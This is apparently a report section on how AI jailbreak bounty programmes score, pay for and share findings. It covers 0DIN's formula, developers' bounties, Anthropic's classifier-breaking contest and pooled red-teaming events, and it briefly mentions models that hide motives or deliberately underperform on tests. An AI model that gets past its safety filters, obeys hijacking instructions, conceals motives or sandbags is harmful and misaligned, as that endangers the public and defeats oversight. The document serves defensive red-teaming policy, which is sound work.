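0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, uses a scale built on different priorities. Its score determines how the programme handles the hundreds of reports it receives each month, according to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula as

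score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*).

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, *M* is the share of tested models affected, *S* is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and *F* (fidelity) is the average quality of the output. If a jailbreak works on only one subject and nobody can redirect it to others, *S* is zero.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80 per cent. These four measures contribute 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24 respectively. Their sum, 0.695, is multiplied by 10 to give a score of 6.95.

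An advantage of this formula is that two people with the same test results will calculate the same score. It also directly measures transfer between models, which neither CJS nor the FMF's framework does. In CJS, breadth means the range of offensive tasks a technique works on, so a jailbreak that works on one model and a jailbreak that works on ten can get the same breadth score.

But the score depends on which models count. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, an older account of the formula, capped the number of models at 10, and the cap has since risen to 31. If the seven affected models in the example were counted out of 31, the score would fall from 6.95 to 6.24, although the jailbreak would be just as dangerous. 0DIN also requires an attack to work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, because it considers those models too likely to break their own content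 rules. The rule sensibly guards against trivial reports, but a pool that used it to reject findings would exclude flaws in the models that most need fixing.

A bigger weakness of the fidelity term is that it measures how completely the model broke a rule, and nothing else in the formula accounts for how much harm the rule was meant to prevent. 0DIN has standard tests for two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. For the dangerous subjects, software checks the output for expected details, such as ingredients and temperatures. For the chapter, it measures how much of the text the model copied. Each test produces a percentage, so a near-perfect copy of the chapter can score as highly for fidelity as near-perfect instructions for a nerve agent.

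It is hard to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded, even before asking how harmful the output is. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental and unresolved problem. It says existing methods rely on poor proxies or judge an answer as a whole, and often disagree with human judgement. It proposes scoring an answer in parts instead. Thal says 0DIN's graded tests distinguish a model that mentions an ingredient in passing from one that gives the full procedure. But scoring against a checklist works only if someone knows in advance what a correct answer contains, so it can't recognise a new exploit or weapon design, which may be the most dangerous kind of output.

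An error in fidelity has a limited effect on 0DIN's score. If the true fidelity in the example were 60 per cent instead of 80, the score would be 6.35. In CJS, by contrast, an assessor who wrongly decided that the output offered no capability gain would assign the finding directly to the bottom level.

### Two findings that the scales rank differently

The first of two invented jailbreaks works on 9 of 10 models, across all 5 vendors and all 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80 per cent. It makes the models explain forbidden material, including hacking techniques, but everything they reveal is already in textbooks or on public websites.

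The second works on only one model, at one vendor, and only for cyberattacks. It lets the user find and exploit serious software flaws that no other available tool can find. Suppose 0DIN could test this output and gave it a fidelity of 90 per cent.

| | Textbook jailbreak | New hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Models affected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Subject term in 0DIN's formula | 1 | 0 |
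| Fidelity | 80% | 90% |
| 0DIN score | 9.25 | 3.35 |
| Capability gain on the CJS scale | 0 | 4 |

On the CJS scale, the first jailbreak rates only as informative. The second gets the top score for capability gain, and assessors could raise its final level because of what it revealed. 0DIN's formula ranks them in the opposite order. With 5 vendors and 10 models in the test, a jailbreak that works on only one model cannot score above 6.65, however dangerous it is.

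The CJS order is clearly better for deciding what to fix immediately. The second jailbreak could help someone attack a hospital tomorrow, while the first provides nothing that person couldn't find in a library. But breadth is still informative, because an attack that beats every developer's safeguards may exploit a weakness in how models follow instructions. That weakness could survive into more capable models, which hold more dangerous information. The first jailbreak is therefore worth researching, even though it isn't an emergency.

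A single score that combines both qualities is hard to use. A clearing house would do better to keep two results. Added capability and ease of use would set the deadline, and the list of affected models would determine who is notified. The developer affected by the second jailbreak would have to act within hours, while all five developers would be notified of the first and have several weeks to deal with it.

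### Who should do the grading?

The developer knows things that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic, for example, says it also uses access controls and monitors activity after the fact, so an attack that gets past the filters might still lead to a banned account. But a developer could also use this knowledge to argue for a low rating. The graders should consider the developer's evidence without letting the developer vote on the rating.

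Other developers aren't neutral either. A rival could gain from a high rating that forces a competitor to withdraw its model, and members that swap reports could agree to rate each other leniently. The clearing house has less direct interest in any one case, although an organisation that exists to handle dangerous jailbreaks may be inclined to find them dangerous. It also can't employ experts in every field.

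No single group has to do all of it. Anthropic's draft points out that capability gain concerns expertise in the field, such as hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers but so awkward to operate that few of them could make it work. Different people can therefore rate different parts:

| Rating | Who could best judge it | Evidence |
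|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | At least three outside experts in the field | The full output, compared with what existing tools can do |
| Scope | Analysts at the clearing house | Tests on a range of tasks |
| Ease of deployment | Testers with no link to the case | How long they take to use the technique from a written description |
| Ease of discovery | Analysts at the clearing house | Public sources and the number of independent reports |

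The clearing house is well placed to judge ease of discovery because it receives reports from every tester. If four people submit the same jailbreak in a month, it is evidently not hard to find. Each developer alone might have received only one of those reports.

For capability gain, the clearing house could use the median of the experts' ratings. If three experts choose 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3, while the average is 2. One biased or mistaken expert can't move the median far when the others agree. If the ratings are 3, 1 and 0, the median of 1 doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so a fourth and fifth expert should review the finding.

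One finding may also need several ratings. If the same jailbreak works on A's highly capable model and D's much weaker one, A's model may give expert help where D's gives only vague advice. Each affected developer should get a rating for its own model. The same experts should judge all the outputs, where possible without knowing which company's model produced each one.

### Speed and appeals

Careful grading takes time, but notice has to go out quickly. The clearing house should therefore issue a provisional rating within a day, and how cautious it should be depends on what the rating will trigger. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs *c*, and that failing to act on a truly severe finding costs *h*. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the finding is severe exceeds

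*c*/(*c* + *h*).

If *h* is 200 units and the loss from a temporary filter is 5, a developer should add the filter when the chance of severity is above about 2.4 per cent. If the loss from withdrawing the whole model is 300 units, the threshold is 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a provisional rating can justify a quick filter without justifying an order that cuts off every user. In the Fable 5 case, the more disruptive response came while people were still arguing about how serious the jailbreak was.

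Testers and developers should both be able to appeal, since they have opposite reasons to be unhappy. A workable procedure could look like this:

1. The clearing house gives both sides the ratings, with a short reason for each.
2. Either side has seven days to challenge a particular rating and supply evidence. A developer might show that a free tool produces the same exploits, for example.
3. Two experts who had no part in the first decision rate the finding without seeing the earlier scores.
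4. If they disagree with each other, a third decides. The clearing house records the change and the reason.

The developer must keep working on the fix while an appeal is pending. If an appeal paused the deadline, a developer could gain time by appealing every rating, even when it expected to lose. Appeals should also be able to lower a rating, despite the CJS rule that nobody may set one below the calculated level. That rule sensibly stops people from explaining away an inconvenient score, but if a tester's exploit turns out not to run, the score itself was wrong.

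Some appeals will depend on evidence the appellant isn't allowed to see. A tester who disputes a rating for D's model may want to know what monitoring D has in place, and D may refuse to show her. The clearing house could let the new experts read D's evidence confidentially and tell the tester only whether it changed the rating. She couldn't check their decision herself, so the clearing house should also publish how often appeals by each developer and by testers succeed. If D won nine appeals in ten and everyone else won two in ten, outsiders would have reason to check whether the experts were favoring D.

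## What do AI developers' own bounty programmes pay for, and what have they found?

A shared pool would have to replace or fit around the bounty programmes that developers already run, most of which are new. When Anthropic began testing payments for jailbreaks in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal way to pay outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI each offer tens of thousands of dollars for a single jailbreak, but they pay only for certain jailbreaks and only to accepted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

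### What companies' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists and looked for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report a flaw at 36 per cent of the companies. Another 40 per cent ran a paid bounty programme, 16 per cent had an unpaid disclosure programme, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accept or exclude some kinds of AI flaw.

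| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't reach | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The study's finding that 27 per cent of policies accept jailbreaks therefore rests on only 11 policies that mention them, 3 of which accept them. The sample also can't include programmes whose terms only invited testers see. Many of the 264 companies build products on someone else's model and can't repair that model. Piao and colleagues suggest that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell testers which model they use, so that testers can report to the developer themselves.

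Companies are most willing to hear about flaws that hurt them or their customers. Nearly all the policies that mention model extraction accept reports of it, and Google explains that its models contain sensitive intellectual property. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41 per cent of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5 per cent of the companies accept reports about them. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incident figures come largely from press coverage, which includes visible failures more often than quiet security breaches.

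Companies that pay for AI flaws mostly price them like ordinary software flaws. Of the 33 programmes Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 used the same price scale for both, nine paid more for an AI flaw than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

### Should a bounty cover jailbreaks?

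Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI similarly says in its policy that these problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly.

The argument about the user's own session works well for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but badly for one that gets it to explain how to make a weapon, because the user is then the attacker and the victims are other people.

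The argument about fixes is stronger, but it doesn't fully support Google's position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a developer can sometimes quickly block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even when it can't, a report could help it recognise the attack in its logs, ban the people using it or delay a riskier model. Software firms also pay for bug reports without expecting to eliminate every bug.

A better objection is that jailbreaks are too easy to produce. Anyone can reword an old trick, so a programme that paid for every result would soon be paying for trivial ones. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find.

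Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with this by running separate, very narrow programmes. These pay only for universal jailbreaks that get the model to answer a fixed set of harmful biology questions. The narrow scope makes claims fairly easy to check and keeps out trivial reports, but it also leaves gaps. For example, a jailbreak that gives excellent help with a cyberattack earns nothing in either biology programme. Still, these programmes show that a developer can pay for some serious jailbreaks without paying for all jailbreaks, so Google's reasons justify a narrow scope better than a complete exclusion.

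Google offers a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two reporting options inside its product, a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content. Google did not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warned on the form that it might not act. Neither option had a place to describe the method, so a tester whose jailbreak worked on hundreds of requests could report only individual bad answers.

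### What each developer pays for now

Three current channels accept reports of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic's biology bounty is open all year to accepted applicants, on terms set out in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme in July. Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks when it brought back Claude Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channel's rules.

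| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to harmful biology questions | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biosafety challenge on GPT-5.6 and later models in scope | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Who may enter | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
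| Confidentiality | Agreement covers even fixed flaws | Agreement required | No agreement, but the tester coordinates publication with Anthropic |
| May the tester tell other affected firms? | Only with Anthropic's consent | No clear permission | Yes |

So the two channels that pay restrict testers the most. A tester who finds a cyber jailbreak that works on three companies' models can warn all three only through the remaining channel, which pays nothing.

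Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per universal jailbreak in August 2024, $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000, and the company kept that amount for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, then doubled it in July 2026. The GPT-5 bounty (OpenAI, 2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. The increases could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the companies fear them more, or that the old rewards attracted too few good testers.

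OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays instead for hidden instructions that hijack someone's agent, agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A separate bounty for ordinary security flaws pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. That is twice the top reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

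OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts agent hijacks only if they work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 critique of these programmes, calls this threshold far too high. The paper is right that unreliable attacks can do plenty of harm. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and a criminal emails it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 50 agents will obey it. OpenAI's detailed rules are a little softer than the headline threshold, allowing partial or probabilistic exploits with a high impact if the tester shows that the result wasn't a fluke.

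Google pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws, according to the same critique. It rewards reports of agents that take harmful actions, leaks of users' private data, model theft, and attacks that let one user manipulate another user's AI system. It pays more for a flaw in an important product, such as Google Search, than for the same flaw in a minor tool.

Microsoft has a severity scale for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues recorded more AI-related changes to its policy than to any other company's, mostly to its ratings and prices. Amazon adds AI products and flaws to its general bounty but explains less. Amazon says problems such as hallucination may concern responsible use, with no clear effect on security.

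Meta and SpaceXAI offer less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, compared seven developers' bounties for model flaws. It found that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as the extraction of training data, and that SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no bounties for model flaws. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks, and that SpaceXAI directed reports about its models to an email address.

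The same essay says a tester outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page includes an open form for universal biological jailbreaks. When Anthropic announced a form of this kind in 2025, it promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days but did not promise payment.

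### What the programmes have found

The most detailed published results come from a contest that Anthropic opened to the public in February 2025. Participants tried to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Contestants had to beat eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and logged more than 300,000 chat interactions, an average of nearly 900 each.

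Four teams beat every level, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. One team used a single universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The contest ran from 3 to 10 February on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it has reason to present the contest as a success, but the basic counts are hard to exaggerate.

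The model and its filters are long out of date, but the contest is still useful evidence about testers. Most of the 339 participants did not beat all eight levels, and only one team did so with a truly universal jailbreak. If skill is this rare, the value of a pool may depend more on keeping a few excellent testers than on signing up thousands. Anthropic also learned within a week, for about the cost of a junior employee, that its filters had a serious hole.

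In May 2025 Anthropic ran another bounty on a newer, unreleased version of the filters. The programme, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and began with testers from the earlier programme. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people took part, how many succeeded or how much it paid in total. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't seem to have said how many universal jailbreaks their current private programmes have found, so outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, a programme offering $50,000 has paid that reward.

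OpenAI publishes some figures for its public safety bounty. According to the June 2026 critique, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026, but the critique dates it to July 2025, which makes six rewards look like a very poor total for a year. The earlier date may come from a private phase, or from confusion with the first biology bounty, which opened on 17 July 2025.

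DIGIT reported that OpenAI had paid for two reports within days of the public launch, at an average of $500 each. If those two no longer fell within the three-month window by the time of the critique, and the other four earned $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. That is less than a tenth of the reward the critique lists for one universal biology jailbreak at the time.

The security bounty has rewarded far more findings than the safety bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. If all six safety rewards came after the public launch, the safety bounty has averaged about two a month.

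The critique's author suspects that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI was rejecting good reports to save money. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. It would help to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the ones it didn't pay for. Paying for six reports out of 500 would mean that most were poor or that OpenAI's standards were very strict, whereas paying for six out of ten would mean that the programme mainly lacked testers.

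### The case for and against confidentiality agreements

Developers have good reasons to ask for secrecy. If a tester posted a working biology jailbreak before the developer fixed it, anyone could use it. Testers in Anthropic's programme also see the harmful test questions, and sometimes filters that Anthropic hasn't launched yet. If the questions leaked, future contestants could prepare for them, and outsiders would learn what Anthropic considers especially dangerous.

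The agreements go further than these reasons require. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under its confidentiality agreement. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the tester keeps quiet for a few months and can warn other affected companies in the meantime.

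Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms drive testers away. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also cite the forum Hacker News, where most comments on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty were critical and at least one interested person balked at the agreement. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many good testers stay away, but the worry is reasonable. A tester who refuses to sign may instead post the jailbreak on social media, causing the leak the agreement was meant to prevent.

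Anthropic's programmes also differ on whether researchers may tell other firms about a flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, asks researchers who find one in several AI services to report it separately to each affected organisation. Its biology programme would stop the same researcher from doing so without permission, though a biology jailbreak that also works on a rival's model is surely at least as urgent as a flaw in a login page.

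Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made its cyber channel more open because of outside pressure, since the US government had just intervened over Fable 5's cyber abilities. That is plausible, but cyber and biology risks also differ. A software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, whereas leaked instructions for making a pathogen may do harm for longer because nobody can patch the pathogen. This justifies keeping biology jailbreaks more secret from the public, but not from another developer whose model may give the same instructions.

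Under the biology programme's terms, Anthropic may share or publish anything testers submit, for safety research and related purposes. It could forward a jailbreak to OpenAI, but the tester who found it would need permission to do the same. Anthropic wouldn't have to scrap the agreement to join a pool. It could promise to send transferable findings to the clearing house, or add a sentence to the agreement that lets testers send them. Adding the sentence would be better, because testers wouldn't have to rely on Anthropic to forward their findings.

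The sentence would need to bar testers from including the test questions or any details of unreleased filters in their reports to the clearing house. That seems manageable, since another developer needs to know how the attack works and has little use for Anthropic's question list.

### The case for and against safe harbour

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so without a safe harbour a tester risks a lawsuit or a ban for doing useful work.

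In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who try in good faith to follow its rules. But Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention account suspensions. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from the policy's scope, although it invites people to report them by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this leaves testers unsure whether the protection applies to them.

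Developers can protect researchers without paying them. In 2024 OpenAI refused to pay for most flaws in its models' behaviour but still extended its safe harbour to research on them. This costs a developer little and would suit those, like Google, that don't want to pay for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that don't, probably because companies with more detailed policies are more likely to mention AI flaws and to include safe-harbour terms.

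The main argument against a broad safe harbour is that criminals could abuse it. In a developer's logs, a tester who asks for nerve-agent instructions looks much like someone who wants to make a nerve agent, and a criminal who got caught could claim to be doing research. If the safe harbour covered anyone who made that claim, developers would find it harder to ban dangerous users.

Developers already have ways to tell testers apart from other users. Anthropic's security bounty makes testers open accounts with a special HackerOne email address and label their requests. Its biology programme gives testers free access to a separate version of the model, which they may use only for authorised testing. Developers can therefore make a generous promise to registered testers without extending it to everyone. These measures don't help someone who finds a jailbreak by accident during ordinary use.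 A developer could promise that person leniency if she stops once she has enough evidence and reports the flaw promptly.

Each safe harbour covers only one developer, which is the greater difficulty for a pool. A tester who wants to know whether her jailbreak works on five companies' models needs permission from all five, and their rules may differ on what she can ask the models to do. Members could solve this by accepting one shared register of testers and one set of rules. Without that, she should test only the model she has permission to attack and let the clearing house try the jailbreak on the others.

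### When one group attacks several developers' models

Some public events have already pooled testers. At the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked chat models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The event showed that direct competitors would let the same crowd attack their models in public, but not that they would share the results or keep the arrangement going all year.

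DEF CON's 2024 exercise paid for reports of flaws in a single open model, OLMo, developed by the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly 500 people took part, and a panel from the institute decided which reports deserved money. The exercise was a useful trial of paying testers, but it did not test sharing them among rival developers.

Three other exercises in 2024 tested different parts of the idea. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran online with NIST that autumn. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models in fairly tame scenarios, such as making a film guide reveal spoilers or a meal planner give harmful advice.

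The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second event, held at the security conference CAMLIS from 24 to 26 October. Four model owners had applied to have their systems attacked, including a text-to-video system. The testers split into two teams and looked for failures in six risk categories. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, covered nine countries and their languages and looked for cultural bias that a developer's own staff might easily miss.

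A pool would do well to copy the order of the American events. An open contest on low-risk tasks can identify strong testers without requiring a CV, and the pool can then give the best of them access to more sensitive systems. This would address a complaint in the June 2026 critique that private bounties shut out capable people with no track record. But skill at getting film spoilers out of a model may not predict skill at beating a biology filter, so the pool would have to raise the difficulty in stages.

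Kennedy and colleagues also argue that such events help small and medium-sized companies that could not otherwise afford serious red teaming. This is one of the better arguments for sharing testers, although several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the events. The CAMLIS exercise lasted three days, and a permanent pool would need to keep testers interested for months.

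Gray Swan's Arena, the platform for its public competitions, comes closer to a permanent pool. It has attracted more than 23,000 testers, who attack models from many developers for prize money. Far fewer are active, since the 464 who entered the 2026 competition are about 2 per cent of that total. Most of the widely transferable attack families in that competition came from one person each. If those people had worked for only one developer, the others might have waited a long time for someone else to have the same idea.

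The Arena's testers already work across companies, so recruiting there would probably cost a pool less than building a community from nothing. But the 2026 competition showed that sharing testers doesn't by itself get their findings to every affected developer.

OpenAI's contest for its open-weight models is a useful comparison because it had one sponsor and a much larger prize. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025). It wanted reports of subtle problems, such as a model that hides its motives or deliberately does badly on tests. Testers could attack the models on their own computers, so they didn't need accounts that OpenAI could ban.

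A developer with enough money can evidently organise a large contest alone, so the largest firms don't need a pool to afford testers, though smaller ones might. Weedon points out, however, that the contest asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities without making clear which ones were already known. A tester could spend weeks on a flaw that OpenAI already knew about. A clearing house that handled reports from many developers would be better placed to warn testers early, perhaps by confirming that a technique was known without revealing who had reported it or which models it worked on.

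Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain how it chose which risks to fix and whether the findings led to real changes. The same questions apply to the private bounties, because a developer can pay a tester without fixing the flaw.

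## How could testers be paid from a shared fund?

Economists' research on software bounties suggests that larger rewards do little to raise the total number of reports but can bring in more of the rare, valuable ones. A shared fund would exist mainly to pay for those.

### What higher rewards buy

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied HackerOne programmes that had received more than 50,000 valid reports between 2014 and early 2020. They estimated that the price elasticity of valid reports was between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme, which means that doubling every reward would bring only 7 to 15 per cent more valid reports. The true response is probably stronger, because their data didn't record how severe the bugs were. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the finding that companies can get good results from modest rewards.

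Google's experience suggests that higher rewards increase some kinds of reports far more than average. In July 2024 it raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google researchers, compared the 18 months before the change with the 6 months after. The elasticity for all bugs was again about 0.2, but valid reports about the most sensitive products rose from about 6 in the first period to about 20 in the second, an elasticity of 7.2.

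Such small counts leave the size of the effect very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted some of the extra reports. When Wang and colleagues grouped bugs by severity instead of by product, the elasticity was only 0.26. Google had raised rewards according to the product, so testers may have chosen the products with higher rewards. To attract severe findings, a pool should therefore tie the reward directly to severity.

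The extra reports came partly from experienced testers who switched to more valuable targets and partly from a few very productive newcomers, though the total number of newcomers hardly changed. Sridhar and Ng cite a similar concentration at HackerOne, where the top 7 per cent of testers submitted nearly 40 per cent of the valid reports. Google may also have drawn some testers away from other companies, since no other large programme raised its rewards at the time. A fund that raised rewards for all its members at once would at least not draw testers from one member to another.

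Bounties also tend to produce less as they get older. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found that discoveries in 35 public HackerOne programmes fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme gets about 40 per cent as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many after a year. Maillart and colleagues also found that new programmes drew testers away from old ones. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of this kind, and suspect the earlier result has the causation backwards, because companies may start programmes when they see existing ones doing well. Both studies found that reports decline with age, but reports to a pool for AI models might decline more slowly, since every new model gives testers something new to attack.

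### What testers complain about

Sridhar and Ng infer from the low elasticity that testers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience, reputation or doing good. *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) studied what testers value and what puts them off, and its findings partly conflict with that inference. Wang and colleagues report that the study found rewards to be among the most important motives. In a summary for a conference talk, Akgul wrote that reputation was, surprisingly, one of the least important.

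Testers may care about money even if elasticity is low. Serious flaws are hard to find, and someone who already spends every evening looking can't find twice as many just because the payment doubles.

The worst problems Akgul describes are companies that don't answer and disputes over reports. A clearing house could reduce both fairly cheaply by promising a reply within a fixed time and giving reasons for each decision. This could be worth as much to testers as a higher reward. If a tester thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of receiving $40,000, the offer is worth $24,000 to her on average. Clear rules that raised the chance to 90 per cent would make it worth $36,000, the same as a $60,000 reward at a 60 per cent chance.

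### Floods of machine-written reports

Language models can now write a plausible report about a bug that doesn't exist, and by 2026 this had forced several bug bounties to close or change. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended theirs in January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes them as saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. According to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* (2026), only about 5 per cent of the reports that curl received in 2025 held up, and volunteers spent between 30 minutes and 3 hours on each false one. For every real report, then, there were about 19 false ones, which wasted roughly 9.5 to 57 hours of work.

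Google had far more staff and still struggled. In spring 2026 it tightened its bounty for open-source software, requiring proof that a bug could be reproduced or a fix that the project had already accepted. But Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through the programme on 1 October, because automated reports were increasing and most of them were invalid.

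A pool for jailbreaks could weed out invented reports more easily than curl can, because each report contains an attack that the clearing house can run automatically. Most invented attacks would fail within minutes, at little cost. Attacks that make a model produce convincing nonsense would be harder to catch, because only an expert can tell that the nonsense is harmless. The pool should therefore screen every report with software first and send only those that pass to experts.

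A refundable deposit would also discourage careless reports. Suppose a machine-written report costs $1 to produce and the reward is $20,000. Sending it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning. If the sender also loses a $50 deposit when the report fails, it needs more than about a 1 in 400 chance. The pool could waive the deposit for testers with a good record and for anyone who can't afford it.

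It would be a mistake to ban testers from using AI, since many good ones do. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that payouts to testers rose 26 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects routine findings to earn less because automated tools find them easily. HackerOne has an interest in saying that bounties are thriving, but Google is also moving money towards difficult findings. It has raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut standard rewards for Chrome, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (ThaiCERT, 2026).

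### The Internet Bug Bounty

The closest precedent for a bounty funded by several firms is the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for open-source software. Thousands of companies depend on this software but none owns it, so no single company has much reason to pay for all the testing. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* says several leading software companies funded the programme and that it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, though HackerOne's policy page dates the programme from 2013. Its payments over more than a decade came to less than a tenth of the $17.1 million that Google paid testers in 2025 alone.

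Before claiming a reward from the fund, a tester had to report a new flaw to the volunteers who maintained the software, then wait for them to confirm it, fix it and publish a notice that named her and rated the flaw's severity. The programme gave 80 per cent of the money to her and 20 per cent to the project for fixing the flaw. If the notice credited several people, only the first to report the flaw got paid. HackerOne's staff met weekly to approve rewards in the programme's earlier years, and monthly by April 2025.

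HackerOne paused new submissions on 27 March 2026 but promised to process existing ones as usual. Its explanation differs from curl's. It says that AI-assisted research is finding flaws faster and in more software, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them has shifted. Invalid reports waste time, but too many valid ones can also overwhelm a programme if nobody has time to write the fixes. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) similarly describes recipients who can't keep up with reading the reports or fixing the flaws.

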